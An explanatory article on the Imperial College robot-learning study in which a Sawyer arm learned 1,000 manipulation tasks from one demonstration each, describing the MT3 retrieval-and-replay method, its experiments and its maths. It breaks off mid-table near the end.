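# The Science Robotics study of a robot that learned 1,000 tasks in a day

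## What did the study report?

Researchers often teach robots manipulation skills, such as picking up a mug or opening a drawer, by showing them what to do, and they have usually needed many demonstrations for each skill. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught one robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks from a single demonstration of each. The demonstrations took 17 hours in total, or about a minute per task. When the robot then attempted the same tasks on its own, it succeeded 78.25% of the time.

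The robot was a single-armed Sawyer with a two-fingered Robotiq 2F-85 gripper. A single RealSense D415 camera on its head recorded RGB-D images, which contain the distance to each point as well as its colour. The robot had no sense of touch, and with one camera it could see only the side of an object that faced it.

### Authors and publication

The four authors, Kamil Dreczkowski, Pietro Vitiello, Vitalis Vosylius and Edward Johns, did the work in the Robot Learning Lab at Imperial College London. Dreczkowski and Vitiello contributed equally. Johns directs the lab, which belongs to the Department of Computing and, according to Imperial College London, studies how robots can learn to handle objects in homes, factories and warehouses. In *Teaching robots like humans*, an interview for the series TechFirst, Johns told Koetsier that his students had physically given all thousand demonstrations.

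Two of the authors, Johns and Vosylius, now have a commercial interest in robots that learn from one demonstration, having founded the Imperial spinout Machenta in late 2025. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data* that the company had raised $40 million in its first large funding round. Machenta is pursuing the same goal with a different method, training its model only on simulated data.

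An early version of the study appeared in 2025 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. In its abstract, Dreczkowski and colleagues reported the thousand tasks and a comparison of methods over 3,450 attempts by the robot. The journal *Science Robotics* published the full paper on 12 November 2025, and Dreczkowski and colleagues posted their own copy online the next day. In the journal abstract, they also reported a further 2,200 attempts that tested their method's capabilities and limitations.

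Popular coverage followed some weeks later. Lomberg (2025) covered the study for a power-electronics trade publication on 19 December, in *Robot Uses AI to Learn 1,000 Tasks in a Single Day*. Knutsson (2026) presented it to Fox News readers as a new report on 4 January, in *Robots learn 1,000 tasks in one day from a single demo*. A January 2026 date for the study is therefore the date of the press coverage.

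The team also released its recordings of the 2,200 attempts as an open dataset. The code is public too, and is linked from the page for *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, a RoboPapers podcast episode with three of the authors.

### Learning from demonstrations

Traditionally, an engineer programs a robot to open a door by specifying the coordinates that the gripper must reach and the path it must follow. Johns explained to Koetsier that this works, but someone has to do it again for every new task. In imitation learning, a person instead guides the robot through a task, such as lowering a teabag into a mug, and the robot's software uses the recording to carry out the task later. Each recorded example is called a demonstration.

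Two robotics terms help describe what the recording contains. The end-effector is the end of the arm that touches things, here the gripper. A pose is a position and an orientation, each given by three numbers. Objects have poses too. If someone turns a mug around on the spot, its position stays the same but its handle points elsewhere, and a gripper that returns to where the handle was will miss it.

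During a demonstration the system stores two things thirty times a second: an image from the camera, and the state of the end-effector. The state consists of the gripper's pose relative to the base of the robot and a note of whether the gripper is open or closed. In the notation of Dreczkowski and colleagues, a demonstration is the sequence

τ = {oᵢ, eᵢ}, for i = 1 to N,

where oᵢ is the image (the "observation") at moment i, eᵢ is the state of the end-effector at that moment, and N is the number of moments. Ten seconds of pouring would thus give 300 pairs. Each demonstration also carries a short description in words, such as "pour from kettle into mug", which distinguishes it from demonstrations of other tasks.

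A demonstrator first brought the gripper, or the thing it was holding, to a suitable starting pose and only then began to record. A recording of pouring from a kettle into a mug, for example, would start with the spout already in place. The authors left out the approach to the object because the route to the starting pose hardly matters, whereas the movement after it has to be right.

A robot also needs a policy, which is the rule or network that turns its observations into actions. All the policies in the study used the same two inputs, a description of the task and a point cloud of the target object. A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace an object's visible surface. Software first cut the object out of the camera image, so the point cloud left out its surroundings.

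The most common way to learn a policy from demonstrations is behavioural cloning (BC). Training adjusts a neural network's weights until the actions it predicts from the recorded observations resemble the demonstrator's. From many recordings of drawers being opened, for example, the network might learn to associate the position of a handle with the direction to pull. After training, it relies on what is stored in its weights and no longer uses the demonstrations.

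Dreczkowski and colleagues developed a method called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), which keeps all the demonstrations in memory. When an instruction arrives, MT3 looks up the most suitable demonstration, moves the gripper to the matching starting pose and repeats the recorded movement. Adding a task requires a new recording but no retraining.

MT3 takes a picture of the scene before it moves, then repeats a recorded movement without correcting it along the way, which is called open-loop replay. Under closed-loop control, a robot keeps observing and adjusting as it moves. If a pair of shorts bunches up halfway through a fold, MT3's arm continues the recorded movement.

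The study's evidence consists of 5,650 rollouts. A rollout is one attempt by the robot to carry out a task on its own, such as putting a slice of toast into a toaster, and it ends in success or failure.

### What counts as a task

The figure of 1,000 depends on what counts as a separate task, which the study defines using three terms. A macro skill is a broad type of manipulation, such as "open", "insert" or "fold". A micro skill is a macro skill applied to one category of object with one kind of motion, so "open oven door sideways" and "open oven door downward" count separately. A task is a micro skill carried out on one particular object, such as "unzip the round pink handbag".

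By this definition, opening ten different boxes amounts to ten tasks, and "open box" does in fact supply ten of the thousand. In total the 1,000 tasks cover 31 macro skills and 534 micro skills, with 402 different objects. They are not spread evenly, as a few of the macro skills show:

| Macro skill | Number of tasks | Examples of micro skills, with the number of tasks in each |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 187 | place plate on coaster (10); place queen on chessboard (1) |
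| Insert | 112 | insert teabag into mug (10); insert coin into piggy bank (1) |
| Pick up | 90 | pick up glass (9); pick up iron (1) |
| Pour | 89 | pour from coffee press into mug (10); pour from carton into jug (1) |
| Fold | 16 | fold shorts (10); fold coaster (1) |
| Swipe | 1 | swipe card on cash register (1) |

Each task is a single interaction between the gripper, or an object in the gripper, and one target object. Making toast and serving it would take at least three tasks: inserting the toast into the toaster, removing it, and placing it on a plate. Dreczkowski and colleagues note that existing planning software could chain tasks together, but the study's success rates are for single tasks. For tasks with something in the gripper, such as stirring with a spoon, they assume that the robot holds the object in the same pose as it did during the demonstration.

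The study distinguishes between seen and unseen tasks. A seen task is one that somebody demonstrated. The robot handles the same object as in the demonstration, but has to adapt to its new position and angle. In an unseen task, the object is new. For instance, the robot may have a demonstration of picking up one mug and now has to pick up another with a different shape.

### The two sets of experiments

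In the first of the study's two parts, the researchers used 3,450 rollouts with 70 objects to find out which way of learning works best when demonstrations are scarce. They divided each movement into an alignment phase, which brings the gripper or a held object to the right starting pose, and an interaction phase, which is the manipulation itself. With an electric plug, alignment means getting the plug in front of the socket, by any path, and interaction means pushing it in. For each phase they tried both behavioural cloning and retrieval, which looks up a stored demonstration. They compared the four resulting combinations with MT-ACT+, a behavioural cloning network that produces the entire movement from approach to finish as a single, or monolithic, policy.

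One experiment varied the number of demonstrations per task from one to 50, using 12 seen and 8 unseen tasks. Another kept the total at 150 demonstrations and spread them over 10, then 30, then 50 tasks, to see whether a wider variety of objects could make up for fewer demonstrations of each. The robot had three attempts at every task. The researchers placed the object at random within an 80 by 45 centimetre area and turned it by up to 180 degrees in either direction from its orientation in the demonstration. MT3, the combination that used retrieval for both phases, performed best at every amount of data they tested.

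The second part tested how well MT3 handled a large number of tasks, without comparing it with another method. The researchers gave MT3 one demonstration of each of the 1,000 tasks, then had the robot make two attempts at each of these and at 100 unseen tasks, for a total of 2,200 rollouts. They surrounded the target object with 5 to 20 others, varied the lighting and changed the target's position. They rotated the target by no more than 45 degrees in either direction, a much narrower range than in the first part.

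The robot succeeded in 78.25% of its attempts on seen tasks (1,565 of 2,000) and 68% of its attempts on unseen tasks (136 of 200).

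## Why had robots needed hundreds of demonstrations for each task?

Before 2025, leading systems that learned many tasks by behavioural cloning typically trained on a couple of hundred demonstrations of each task, partly because a single network had to learn so much from the recordings.

A network learning to put bread into a toaster has to learn the toaster's shape, how the movement should change when the toaster is turned, which motor commands produce that movement, and which of its tasks the instruction refers to. The recordings don't separate these problems, so the network must solve them together. With only two or three demonstrations, many rules fit the data equally well, and most of them fail once the toaster faces another way. Dreczkowski and colleagues trained networks to imitate demonstrations using this little data, and concluded that the networks had resorted to memorising them.

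Small errors can also grow once the robot starts moving. Demonstrators usually keep to a good path, so their recordings contain few examples of a gripper in the wrong place. If the network steers the gripper half a centimetre too far to the left, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contained, so the next prediction is likely to be worse and the gripper drifts further. Roboticists call this compounding error, and they use the term "covariate shift" for the mismatch between the situations in training and those the robot meets. More demonstrations help because they cover more of the situations a robot might drift into.

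The kind of recording matters as well as the number. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) had operators watch the robot and take over when it was about to make a mistake, then added these corrections to the training data. When trained on ordinary demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl 27% of the time. When trained on a dataset of the same size in which half the examples were corrected attempts, it succeeded 53% of the time. Across eight tasks, the success rate rose from 23% to 47%.

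Another remedy, called action chunking, is to have the network predict a short run of actions instead of one at a time, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. *RoboAgent* (Bharadhwaj, Vakil and colleagues, 2023) used it in a network named MT-ACT, which the Imperial team later adapted into MT-ACT+. Runs of 20 actions worked best. With runs of 40, performance fell by more than 20%, apparently because the robot went too long without correcting itself.

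Behavioural cloning can fail completely with a single demonstration. In *Demonstrate Once, Imitate Immediately (DOME)*, Valassakis, Papagiannis and colleagues (2022) used it to train a separate policy for each of seven tasks, including picking up a cup and hammering in a plastic nail, with one demonstration per task. They tested each policy with the object in 30 different poses, and all 210 attempts failed.

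### How much data did earlier systems use?

Dreczkowski and colleagues cite BC-Z, MT-ACT, RT-1 and ALOHA Unleashed to show how much data behavioural cloning had used. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a network for mobile robots in office kitchens. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) taught two-armed robots to tie shoelaces and hang up shirts.

| System | Demonstrations | Tasks | Average per task | Collection |
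|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 25,877 | 100 | 259 | 12 robots, 7 operators, 125 hours of robot time |
| RT-1 | about 130,000 | 744 | 175 | 13 robots, 17 months |
| MT-ACT | 7,500 | 38 | 197 | 4 kitchen set-ups, 2 months |
| ALOHA Unleashed | about 26,000 | 5 | 5,250 | 10 robots, 35 operators, 8 months |

Dreczkowski and colleagues say BC-Z, RT-1 and MT-ACT averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task, though BC-Z's actual average was slightly above that range. They give about 8,000 per task for ALOHA Unleashed, but only shirt-hanging had close to that many, with 8,658. The other four tasks had between 3,198 and 5,247.

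At BC-Z's rate, 1,000 tasks would take nearly 259,000 demonstrations and 1,250 hours of robot time, compared with the Imperial team's 17 hours. But the averages measure how much data each team collected, not necessarily how much each task needed.

Brohan and colleagues came closer to measuring how many demonstrations RT-1 needed by retraining it on less data. With all the data, RT-1 succeeded in 97% of attempts at tasks it had seen in training. Capping the data at 200 demonstrations per task lowered this to 71%, and a cap of 50 lowered it to 59%. The cap of 200 removed about half the dataset, so some tasks must have had far more demonstrations than the average of 175.

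Brohan and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the data mattered more than its quantity. When they removed a quarter of the tasks but kept 97% of the demonstrations, success on tasks seen in training fell to 86%, and success on new instructions fell from 76% to 67%.

In BC-Z, demonstrations of one task also helped the network learn others. Jang and colleagues had 1,000 demonstrations of placing the bottle in the ceramic bowl, more than for any other task. A network trained on these alone succeeded 5% of the time, whereas one trained on the demonstrations of all the tasks reached 52%. The researchers suspected that using several robots and operators had made the recordings of a single task harder to learn from. Whatever the reason, the average number of demonstrations per task understates how much data the bottle task relied on.

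Zhao and colleagues found that teaching a robot to hang a shirt took more data when the shirt started out untidy. With a flat, centred shirt, training on half of the demonstrations worked as well as training on all of them. With a crumpled or rotated one, halving the data cut the success rate from 70% to 20%, and a quarter of the data produced no successes. Some demonstrations also lowered the success rate. When Zhao and colleagues took a quarter of the data and kept only the shorter half of those recordings, which tended to contain fewer mistakes, success with the flat shirt rose from 30% to 55%.

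These systems also faced different tests from the Imperial robot. RT-1 was tested in unfamiliar kitchens, and BC-Z attempted 29 tasks that nobody had demonstrated, succeeding 32% of the time when given written instructions. Shirt-hanging has many stages and requires two arms, while each of the Imperial tasks is a single interaction. The teams also counted tasks differently. Brohan and colleagues counted every distinct instruction as a task, and 337 of their 744 tasks involved moving one object near another.

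These figures show how much data it had taken to build a robot with many skills by behavioural cloning, and why a method that needs less data would be useful. They do not prove that a simple task needs 200 demonstrations.

### Learning from one demonstration

Other researchers tried to get more use from a single demonstration. An early approach was to adapt the recorded movement to the new scene. In a paper published in 2016, John Schulman and colleagues did this with non-rigid registration, which finds how to bend and stretch one shape so that it lies over another. They then applied the same distortion to the gripper's recorded path to get a path for the new scene. If a cloth lies in a slightly different curve, for instance, the path curves to match.

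The method was meant for deformable objects. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns, 2023) reports that, with a single demonstration, it handled only small changes in an object's pose. It seemed to need several demonstrations to cover a larger area.

In 2017 Yan Duan and colleagues took a different approach in a paper also titled *One-Shot Imitation Learning*. They trained a network on many related tasks so that it could then perform a new task by following a single demonstration. Each new task needs little data as a result, but the initial training takes a great deal. In 2022 Valassakis and colleagues judged that such methods could mostly handle only small variations on their training tasks. The idea lasted, though, and in *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) Huang, Li and colleagues name one-shot imitation as one of the two historical roots of their field, which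 now includes large pretrained models.

The Imperial lab's method began with *Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (Johns, 2021), which divided each movement into an approach and an interaction, as the thousand-task study later did. If the gripper starts the interaction in the same pose relative to the object as in the demonstration, repeating the recorded velocities should have the same effect. The robot then only has to learn to find that starting pose, which Johns called the bottleneck.

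To teach the robot a task, a person demonstrated it once, starting from the bottleneck pose. The robot then moved its wrist camera around the object by itself, taking pictures from many angles and recording where the bottleneck was each time. These pictures trained a network to find the bottleneck from a single image. When attempting the task, the robot moved towards the predicted pose, made a final correction at close range and replayed the demonstration. The robot didn't touch the object while collecting the training pictures, so nobody had to put the object back between them.

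Johns tested the method on eight tasks, with 20 object poses for each, and it succeeded 70% of the time on average. It never failed at putting a lid on a bottle, opening a box or scooping up a small bag. It inserted a plug into a socket in 45% of attempts and a knife into a narrow slot in only 10%. Without the last correction, the average success rate fell to 44%. Replaying a movement cannot make up for a poor starting position, so success depended largely on precision at the bottleneck.

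For each new task, the robot still had to collect pictures and train a network, which took about an hour when Valassakis and colleagues reproduced the method. They removed this step in DOME by training two networks in advance, entirely on simulated images of varied objects. One network picks out the target object in the camera image, and the other steers the gripper until the live view matches a picture taken at the bottleneck, a technique called visual servoing. DOME could attempt a task as soon as the demonstration ended.

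Across the seven tasks, DOME succeeded an average of 99% of the time with the object on its own and 96% with other objects around it. Johns's method succeeded 75% and 28% of the time. Its training had included no clutter, while DOME's first network removed the clutter from the image.

DOME's tests were also limited to objects within an area of about 20 by 15 centimetres, and the robot always handled the same object as in the demonstration. Valassakis and colleagues warned that even a small change in the object's shape could make the recorded movement unsuitable. The camera was on the robot's wrist, where an object in the gripper can block its view.

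Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns replaced the wrist camera with an external one. Their system takes one depth image before the demonstration and another before the robot's attempt, estimates how the object has moved between the two, and shifts the whole recorded path accordingly. They called this trajectory transfer, and MT3 builds directly on it.

They tried eight ways of estimating the object's movement on ten tasks, such as scooping an egg from a pan and putting a plate into a dishwasher rack. At its best, trajectory transfer outperformed DOME by 22% on average. It also suited tasks for which a wrist camera's view is not enough, such as putting the plate into the rack.

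The replay's weakness was that it needed a precise estimate of the object's position and rotation. In about 1,500 trials, Vitiello and colleagues deliberately offset the gripper's starting position and recorded how often the replay still worked. From these trials they calculated that an error of about two degrees in the object's estimated rotation, or about two centimetres in its position, would cut the average success rate to roughly 50%. Two degrees matter because the system measures rotation from the camera, so at a distance of 80 centimetres the target is displaced by almost three centimetres. In simulation, even the best of the eight estimators was out by 4.3 degrees on average, although the wide spread of its errors suggests that a few large misses inflated this figure.

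### Choosing which demonstration to use

In all these methods, the robot started with the right demonstration, but a robot with hundreds of recordings has to choose one. In 2024 Norman Di Palo and Johns added this step, called retrieval, to the replay approach with DINOBot. It uses vision foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on images, to retrieve a demonstration and align the gripper with the object.

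Other researchers used retrieval to improve the training of neural networks. Behavior Retrieval (2023) and FlowRetrieval (2024) start with a few demonstrations of a new task, search a large collection of older recordings for useful material, and train a policy on what they find. Behavior Retrieval searches with the new task as its query, while FlowRetrieval compares optical flow, the pattern of motion between successive images. The search ends before the robot acts, and the policy then works like any other cloned policy.

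A 2021 method called Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors (VINN) stores images from demonstrations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took at that moment. At every step while the robot is moving, VINN finds the stored images most like the current view and derives the next action from the actions paired with them. This lets the robot respond to changes, but a poor match at one step can lead it to a view that has no good match at the next.

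MT3 searches once, before the robot moves, and retrieves an entire demonstration. The robot therefore carries out a movement that a person performed from start to finish, and can't switch between incompatible recordings halfway through. If someone has demonstrated two ways of opening a box, for example, MT3 follows one of them. The drawback is that the whole attempt depends on that one choice, whereas a step-by-step method can search again after a bad match.

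### What was missing by 2025?

By 2025, researchers had tested behavioural cloning on hundreds of tasks, using abundant data. Replay needed very little data, but they had tested it on only a few tasks. Johns used eight, Valassakis and colleagues seven, and Vitiello and colleagues ten. According to Dreczkowski and colleagues, work that split movements into alignment and interaction had typically taught one task at a time. It was unclear whether such a method would still work when it had to pick the right demonstration from a large and varied collection.

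Earlier studies had also typically used one pairing of methods, such as visual servoing followed by replay. If a pairing did well, it was hard to tell whether the alignment, the replay or simply splitting the task in two was responsible. Finding out required swapping one part at a time, as Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial later did. They found no earlier systematic comparison of this kind for robots learning many tasks from a few demonstrations each.

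## How does the robot learn a task from one demonstration?

MT3 finds the target object in the camera image, chooses a stored demonstration, moves the gripper to the matching starting pose and repeats the recorded movement. Dreczkowski and colleagues used neural networks for some of this work, all trained beforehand on data other than the thousand demonstrations.

### Recording the demonstration

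A recording covers only the interaction phase, so its first pose shows where the gripper should be when the interaction begins. MT3 uses this pose as the target for the alignment phase. In a demonstration of picking up a mug, for example, the gripper might start ten centimetres from the mug, with its fingers open and pointing at the handle. In every later attempt, the interaction has to begin from the same pose relative to the mug.

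The software also has to find the mug in the recorded images. It takes the object's name from the recording's description and passes it to Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in images by name. Another network, XMem, tracks the object through the later images, even when something hides part or all of it. MT3 needs only the first image, and the later ones were for the study's behavioural cloning networks.

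A demonstration therefore takes up little storage. Ten seconds of movement is 300 gripper poses, or roughly eight kilobytes. The image is about 1.5 megabytes uncompressed if it has the 640 by 480 pixels that Vitiello and colleagues used in 2023, so a thousand demonstrations would fit into about 1.5 gigabytes.

### From image to point cloud

Before each attempt, the camera takes a new picture, and the software cuts out the target object. It then turns each remaining pixel into a point in space. For this it needs the distance to the point, which the depth camera measures, and the camera's focal length. If a pixel is u columns to the right of the image's centre, the corresponding point lies

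X = uZ / f

to the right of the camera's line of sight, where Z is the measured depth and f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a pixel 60 columns off centre on a mug 0.8 metres away belongs to a point 8 centimetres to the side. The same calculation with rows gives the height.

The software then converts the points from the camera's coordinates to those of the robot's base. This requires knowing exactly where the camera is mounted on the robot, and measuring that location is called calibration. The stored point clouds and the new one then share the same coordinates, so a difference between two clouds of the same mug shows that the mug has moved.

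Depth cameras often measure glass and shiny metal wrongly. Dreczkowski and colleagues found that the measurements of such objects were much the same each time, and the robot could still handle them. MT3 compares one view of an object with another, so it can tolerate an error in the measured shape as long as the same error appears in both views.

### Choosing a recording

MT3 first narrows down the recordings by their descriptions. It matches the instruction against a template to extract the name of the micro skill, such as "open bottle", and keeps only the recordings of that skill. The object's shape isn't enough to identify the skill, because a bottle looks the same whether someone wants the robot to open it, shake it or pick it up.

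In the thousand-task experiment, this step left few recordings to choose from. The micro skill with the most recordings, inserting shorts into a washing machine, had 11. Many had only one, so no selection was needed for those.

Because of this filter, recordings of drawers and kettles have no effect on how the robot opens a bottle. Dreczkowski and colleagues suggest that this is why retrieval still worked well with more skills in their first set of experiments. With the same number of demonstrations per task, the methods that used retrieval did at least as well on 50 tasks as on 12. But the two sets of tasks covered different skills, so they may not have been equally difficult.

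Template matching works only if the user phrases the instruction in the expected way. In a small trial, Dreczkowski and colleagues gave the list of micro skills to Grok 3, a large language model, and tested it with more casual requests. It matched "rinse the glass" to "wash glass with water", and chose a suitable skill for all six single-step requests they report. It also broke down making and serving toast into three skills in the right order. But its plan for making a cocktail had the robot pour from a jigger without first putting down the bottle. The trial did not test whether the robot could carry out the chosen skills.

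If several recordings remain, MT3 compares the objects in them with the one in front of the robot. It uses an encoder, a network that condenses each point cloud into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is based on PointNet++, a network designed for point clouds. It was trained to predict occupancy grids, which divide space into small cells and mark the ones an object fills. Predicting these correctly requires an embedding that preserves both the object's shape and its pose.

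MT3 then calculates the cosine similarity between the new embedding, a, and each stored one, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but this example uses two. If the new mug has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a recording with (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one with (1, 0) scores 0.80, so MT3 chooses the first. The software calculates the recordings' embeddings in advance, so it only has to produce one new embedding per attempt.

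To see what the encoder had learned, Dreczkowski and colleagues plotted embeddings of backpacks, toasters, boxes and pans. Each category formed its own cluster, with smaller clusters for individual objects. Within these clusters, objects in similar poses lay close together. The encoder ignores colour, so a red box and a blue box of the same shape should produce nearly the same embedding.

The similarity score combines shape and pose. The recorded movement has to suit the object's shape, and the next step, estimating how far the object has turned, is more reliable when the turn is small. The recording that best matches the shape may not have the closest pose. For example, MT3 might have one recording of the same mug facing another way and one of a slightly different mug at almost the right angle. The first could make the alignment harder, and the second could give MT3 a less suitable movement.

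Such conflicts become more common as a micro skill includes more objects. Dreczkowski and colleagues use this to explain why success on demonstrated objects fell when they spread 150 demonstrations over more tasks. Each object also had fewer recordings in that experiment, which may have contributed to the drop. Success on new objects rose because the greater variety of objects made a close match more likely.

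### Where should the gripper start?

Suppose someone moves the mug after the demonstration. If the gripper's starting pose moves in exactly the same way, the gripper will again be in the right place relative to the mug. MT3 uses a rule for this that Vitiello and colleagues derived.

Let O_demo and O_test be the mug's pose in the demonstration and in the new scene, and let T_demo and T_test be the gripper's starting pose in each. All four are matrices that describe a position and an orientation relative to the robot's base. Multiplying the gripper's pose by the inverse of the mug's pose gives the gripper's pose relative to the mug. This should be the same in both scenes:

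O_test⁻¹ × T_test = O_demo⁻¹ × T_demo

Multiplying both sides by O_test gives

T_test = O_test × O_demo⁻¹ × T_demo = T_δ × T_demo

where T_δ = O_test × O_demo⁻¹ is the mug's movement between the two scenes. MT3 therefore never has to know the mug's pose in either scene, only how it changed. Nobody has to supply a 3D model of the mug or decide which side counts as its front.

MT3 estimates T_δ from the two point clouds, starting with a network that Vitiello and colleagues developed. The network receives 2,048 coloured points from each cloud and predicts how far the object has turned, within a range of −45 to 45 degrees. The software then turns the demonstration's cloud by that angle and moves it so that its centre matches the new cloud's centre. Vitiello and colleagues also trained a second network to improve on this centring, but it made no significant difference.

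The network predicts rotation only about the vertical axis, as when someone turns a mug on a table, so it can't represent a mug that has fallen on its side. Vitiello and colleagues had tried to predict rotation in all directions, but the results were too inaccurate. They judged that objects stay upright in most manipulation tasks.

Vitiello and colleagues trained the network on about 226,000 pairs of simulated images. Each pair showed the same object in two places and under different lighting, rotated by up to 45 degrees from one image to the other. The objects came from two public collections of 3D models. The simulated camera had nearly the same viewpoint as the real one, with random shifts of up to one centimetre and two degrees to allow for calibration errors. The researchers used 71 pairs of real photographs, showing seven household objects, to help decide when to stop training.

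The 45-degree limit helps explain why MT3 looks for a recording with a similar pose. In the first set of experiments, the object could face any direction. With only one recording, about three-quarters of the possible orientations were outside the network's training range. Several recordings at different angles made it more likely that one was close enough. In the thousand-task experiment, the researchers never turned an object by more than 45 degrees, so a single recording was always within range.

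MT3 then refines the network's estimate with Generalised ICP, a version of the iterative closest point (ICP) algorithm. ICP pairs each point in one cloud with the nearest point in the other, finds the movement that brings the pairs closest together, and repeats the process from the new position. The generalised version also accounts for which way the surface around each point faces. Both can settle on a wrong fit if they start far from the right one. The risk is greater with a single camera, because it may see different sides of the object in the two scenes.

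Vitiello and colleagues had tested the network and ordinary ICP separately, on ten real tasks with ten attempts each. ICP tried roughly 100 random starting positions before each attempt. The robot succeeded 78% of the time with the network and 74% with ICP, but each method did better on different tasks. With the network, the robot grasped a mug by its handle in all ten attempts, compared with six for ICP. It placed a lid on a pot three times with the network and seven times with ICP. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the results suggest why combining the two methods could help.

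### A worked example

This invented example shows the calculation above, with positions in metres. In the demonstration, the mug is at (0.50, 0.10) and the gripper starts at (0.50, 0.00), ten centimetres away and facing the mug. In the new scene, the mug is at (0.60, −0.20) and has turned 30 degrees anticlockwise.

In two dimensions, T_δ moves any point (x, y) to a new point (x′, y′):

x′ = x cos 30° − y sin 30° + 0.217

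y′ = x sin 30° + y cos 30° − 0.537

The last number in each line makes the mug end up in the right place. These numbers differ from the distances that the mug moved, which were 0.10 and −0.30, because the formula first rotates everything around the robot's base. For the mug, the result is (0.60, −0.20), as it should be. For the gripper,

x′ = 0.50 × 0.866 − 0 + 0.217 = 0.65

y′ = 0.50 × 0.5 + 0 − 0.537 = −0.29

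so it should start at about (0.65, −0.29). It must also turn 30 degrees anticlockwise, so that it faces the mug again.

Now suppose that MT3 gets the mug's position right but estimates a turn of 35 degrees instead of 30. The gripper's starting point swings around the mug by an extra 5 degrees, which moves it by

2 × 0.10 × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.0087 metres

or about 0.9 centimetres. From 20 centimetres away, the error would be about 1.7 centimetres.

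Vitiello and colleagues calculated a larger effect for a rotation about the camera. An error of about two degrees cut the average success rate to roughly 50%, as did a position error of about two centimetres. The effect differs because the centre of rotation differs. Their calculation introduced an error in rotation without changing anything else to compensate. When the software centres one cloud on the other after turning it, the object stays in roughly the right place even if the angle is wrong. But they also found that errors in rotation and position often partly cancelled out, and that the robot performed better than the calculation would suggest.

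Calibration errors also tend to cancel out. If the software places the camera one centimetre too far to the left, it misplaces the mug by the same amount in both scenes. The mug's estimated movement is therefore still correct unless the mug has turned, in which case part of the error remains. Vitiello and colleagues estimated that a calibration error of about four degrees or seven centimetres would cut the average success rate to roughly 50%.

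A motion planner then finds a path for the arm to reach the starting pose. The demonstration does not affect this path.

### Repeating the movement

MT3 applies T_δ only to the starting pose, then has the robot repeat the gripper's recorded velocities from there. The velocities are in the gripper's own frame, so they describe movement relative to the gripper, such as forward, left or up, instead of relative to the room. Vitiello and colleagues also used this method, because the robot moved jerkily when they applied T_δ to every recorded pose and made the arm follow the resulting path.

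In theory, both approaches produce the same path. Let Tᵢ be the gripper's pose at moment i, and let Dᵢ be its movement from that moment to the next, as described in its own frame. In the demonstration, each new pose follows from the last:

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ × Dᵢ

If the robot starts at T_δ × T₁ and makes the same movements, its second pose is T_δ × T₁ × D₁, which equals T_δ × T₂. The same holds for every later step, so the whole path turns and shifts with the mug, even though MT3 transformed only the first pose.

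Suppose the demonstrator in the example moved the gripper forward at five centimetres per second for two seconds. The recording then contains 60 steps, each about 1.7 millimetres long. Forward was along the y-axis in the demonstration, but the gripper has turned 30 degrees in the new scene, so forward now points diagonally towards the mug.

| Attempt | Gripper starts at | Turned by | Gripper ends at |
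|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | (0.500, 0.000) | 0° | (0.500, 0.100) |
| New scene, correct estimate | (0.650, −0.287) | 30° | (0.600, −0.200) |
| New scene, estimate 5° too large | (0.657, −0.282) | 35° | (0.600, −0.200) |
| New scene, velocities in the base's frame | (0.650, −0.287) | 30° | (0.650, −0.187) |

In the last row, the robot repeats the movement relative to its base and misses the centre of the mug by about five centimetres. When the estimate is 5 degrees too large, the gripper starts in the wrong place but still reaches the centre, because its direction is wrong by the same angle. The error still matters, because the gripper arrives at an angle and would miss a handle five centimetres from the centre by about 0.4 centimetres.

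Johns told Koetsier that the lab's robots could currently handle tasks that involve fairly smooth movements and require precision of "maybe half a centimeter or so", such as picking things up and opening doors and drawers. An error of 0.4 centimetres might not matter when grasping a handle, but it could be too much for inserting a plug.

A real arm takes a moment to reach each commanded speed, so its path differs slightly from the calculated one. Vitiello and colleagues found that replaying velocities still worked better than a system that tracked the path.

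The same method works when the gripper is holding something. If it is holding a kettle, moving the gripper to the right pose also brings the spout to the right place above the mug. This only works if the kettle sits in the gripper as it did in the demonstration, because if it has slipped by a centimetre, the robot will pour a centimetre off target.

### Handling a new object

If the robot has never seen a mug before, MT3 chooses the most similar one in memory and treats the two as identical. It estimates the movement that would lay the stored point cloud over the new one, even though the shapes differ, and uses the result as T_δ. It does not change the recorded movement.

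This often works because objects of the same type tend to require similar movements. Mugs come in many sizes, but the handle is usually on the side, at roughly the same height relative to the body. The gripper's open fingers also leave some room around the handle, so they can still close on one that is slightly further out than in the demonstration. Dreczkowski and colleagues attribute MT3's success with new objects to both the similar movements and this tolerance for small differences.

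Problems are likely when a new object matches the stored one overall but differs in the part that matters for the task. The network that aligns the two point clouds has no information about the task, so it gives that part no special weight. If a new mug has the same body as the stored one but a much lower handle, the two clouds may overlap well while the gripper is at the wrong height.

MT3 also can't combine recordings. Suppose it has one demonstration of pouring into a glass 8 centimetres tall and another with a glass 16 centimetres tall. For a 12-centimetre glass, the best pouring height might be halfway between the two, but MT3 has to follow one recording or the other. A new demonstration with a medium-sized glass would solve the problem for that glass and others like it.

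### What does the robot learn?

MT3 learns a task by adding a recording to memory, without changing any network's weights. The software identifies the object in the first image, calculates its embedding and stores both with the recorded movement. The robot can attempt the task immediately.

Johns told Koetsier that with traditional imitation learning, someone would have to collect hundreds of demonstrations and then wait a couple of days for a network to train. His lab wants a visitor to be able to think of a task, teach it to the robot and immediately watch the robot perform it. MT3 removes the wait for training, but its existing components still have to be able to handle the task.

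Those components needed a great deal of data before the first demonstration. Johns described the system as a combination of simulated data and one demonstration per task. The demonstration shows what to do with the object, while most of the ability to find and align objects comes from earlier training:

| Component | What it does in MT3 | How it learned |
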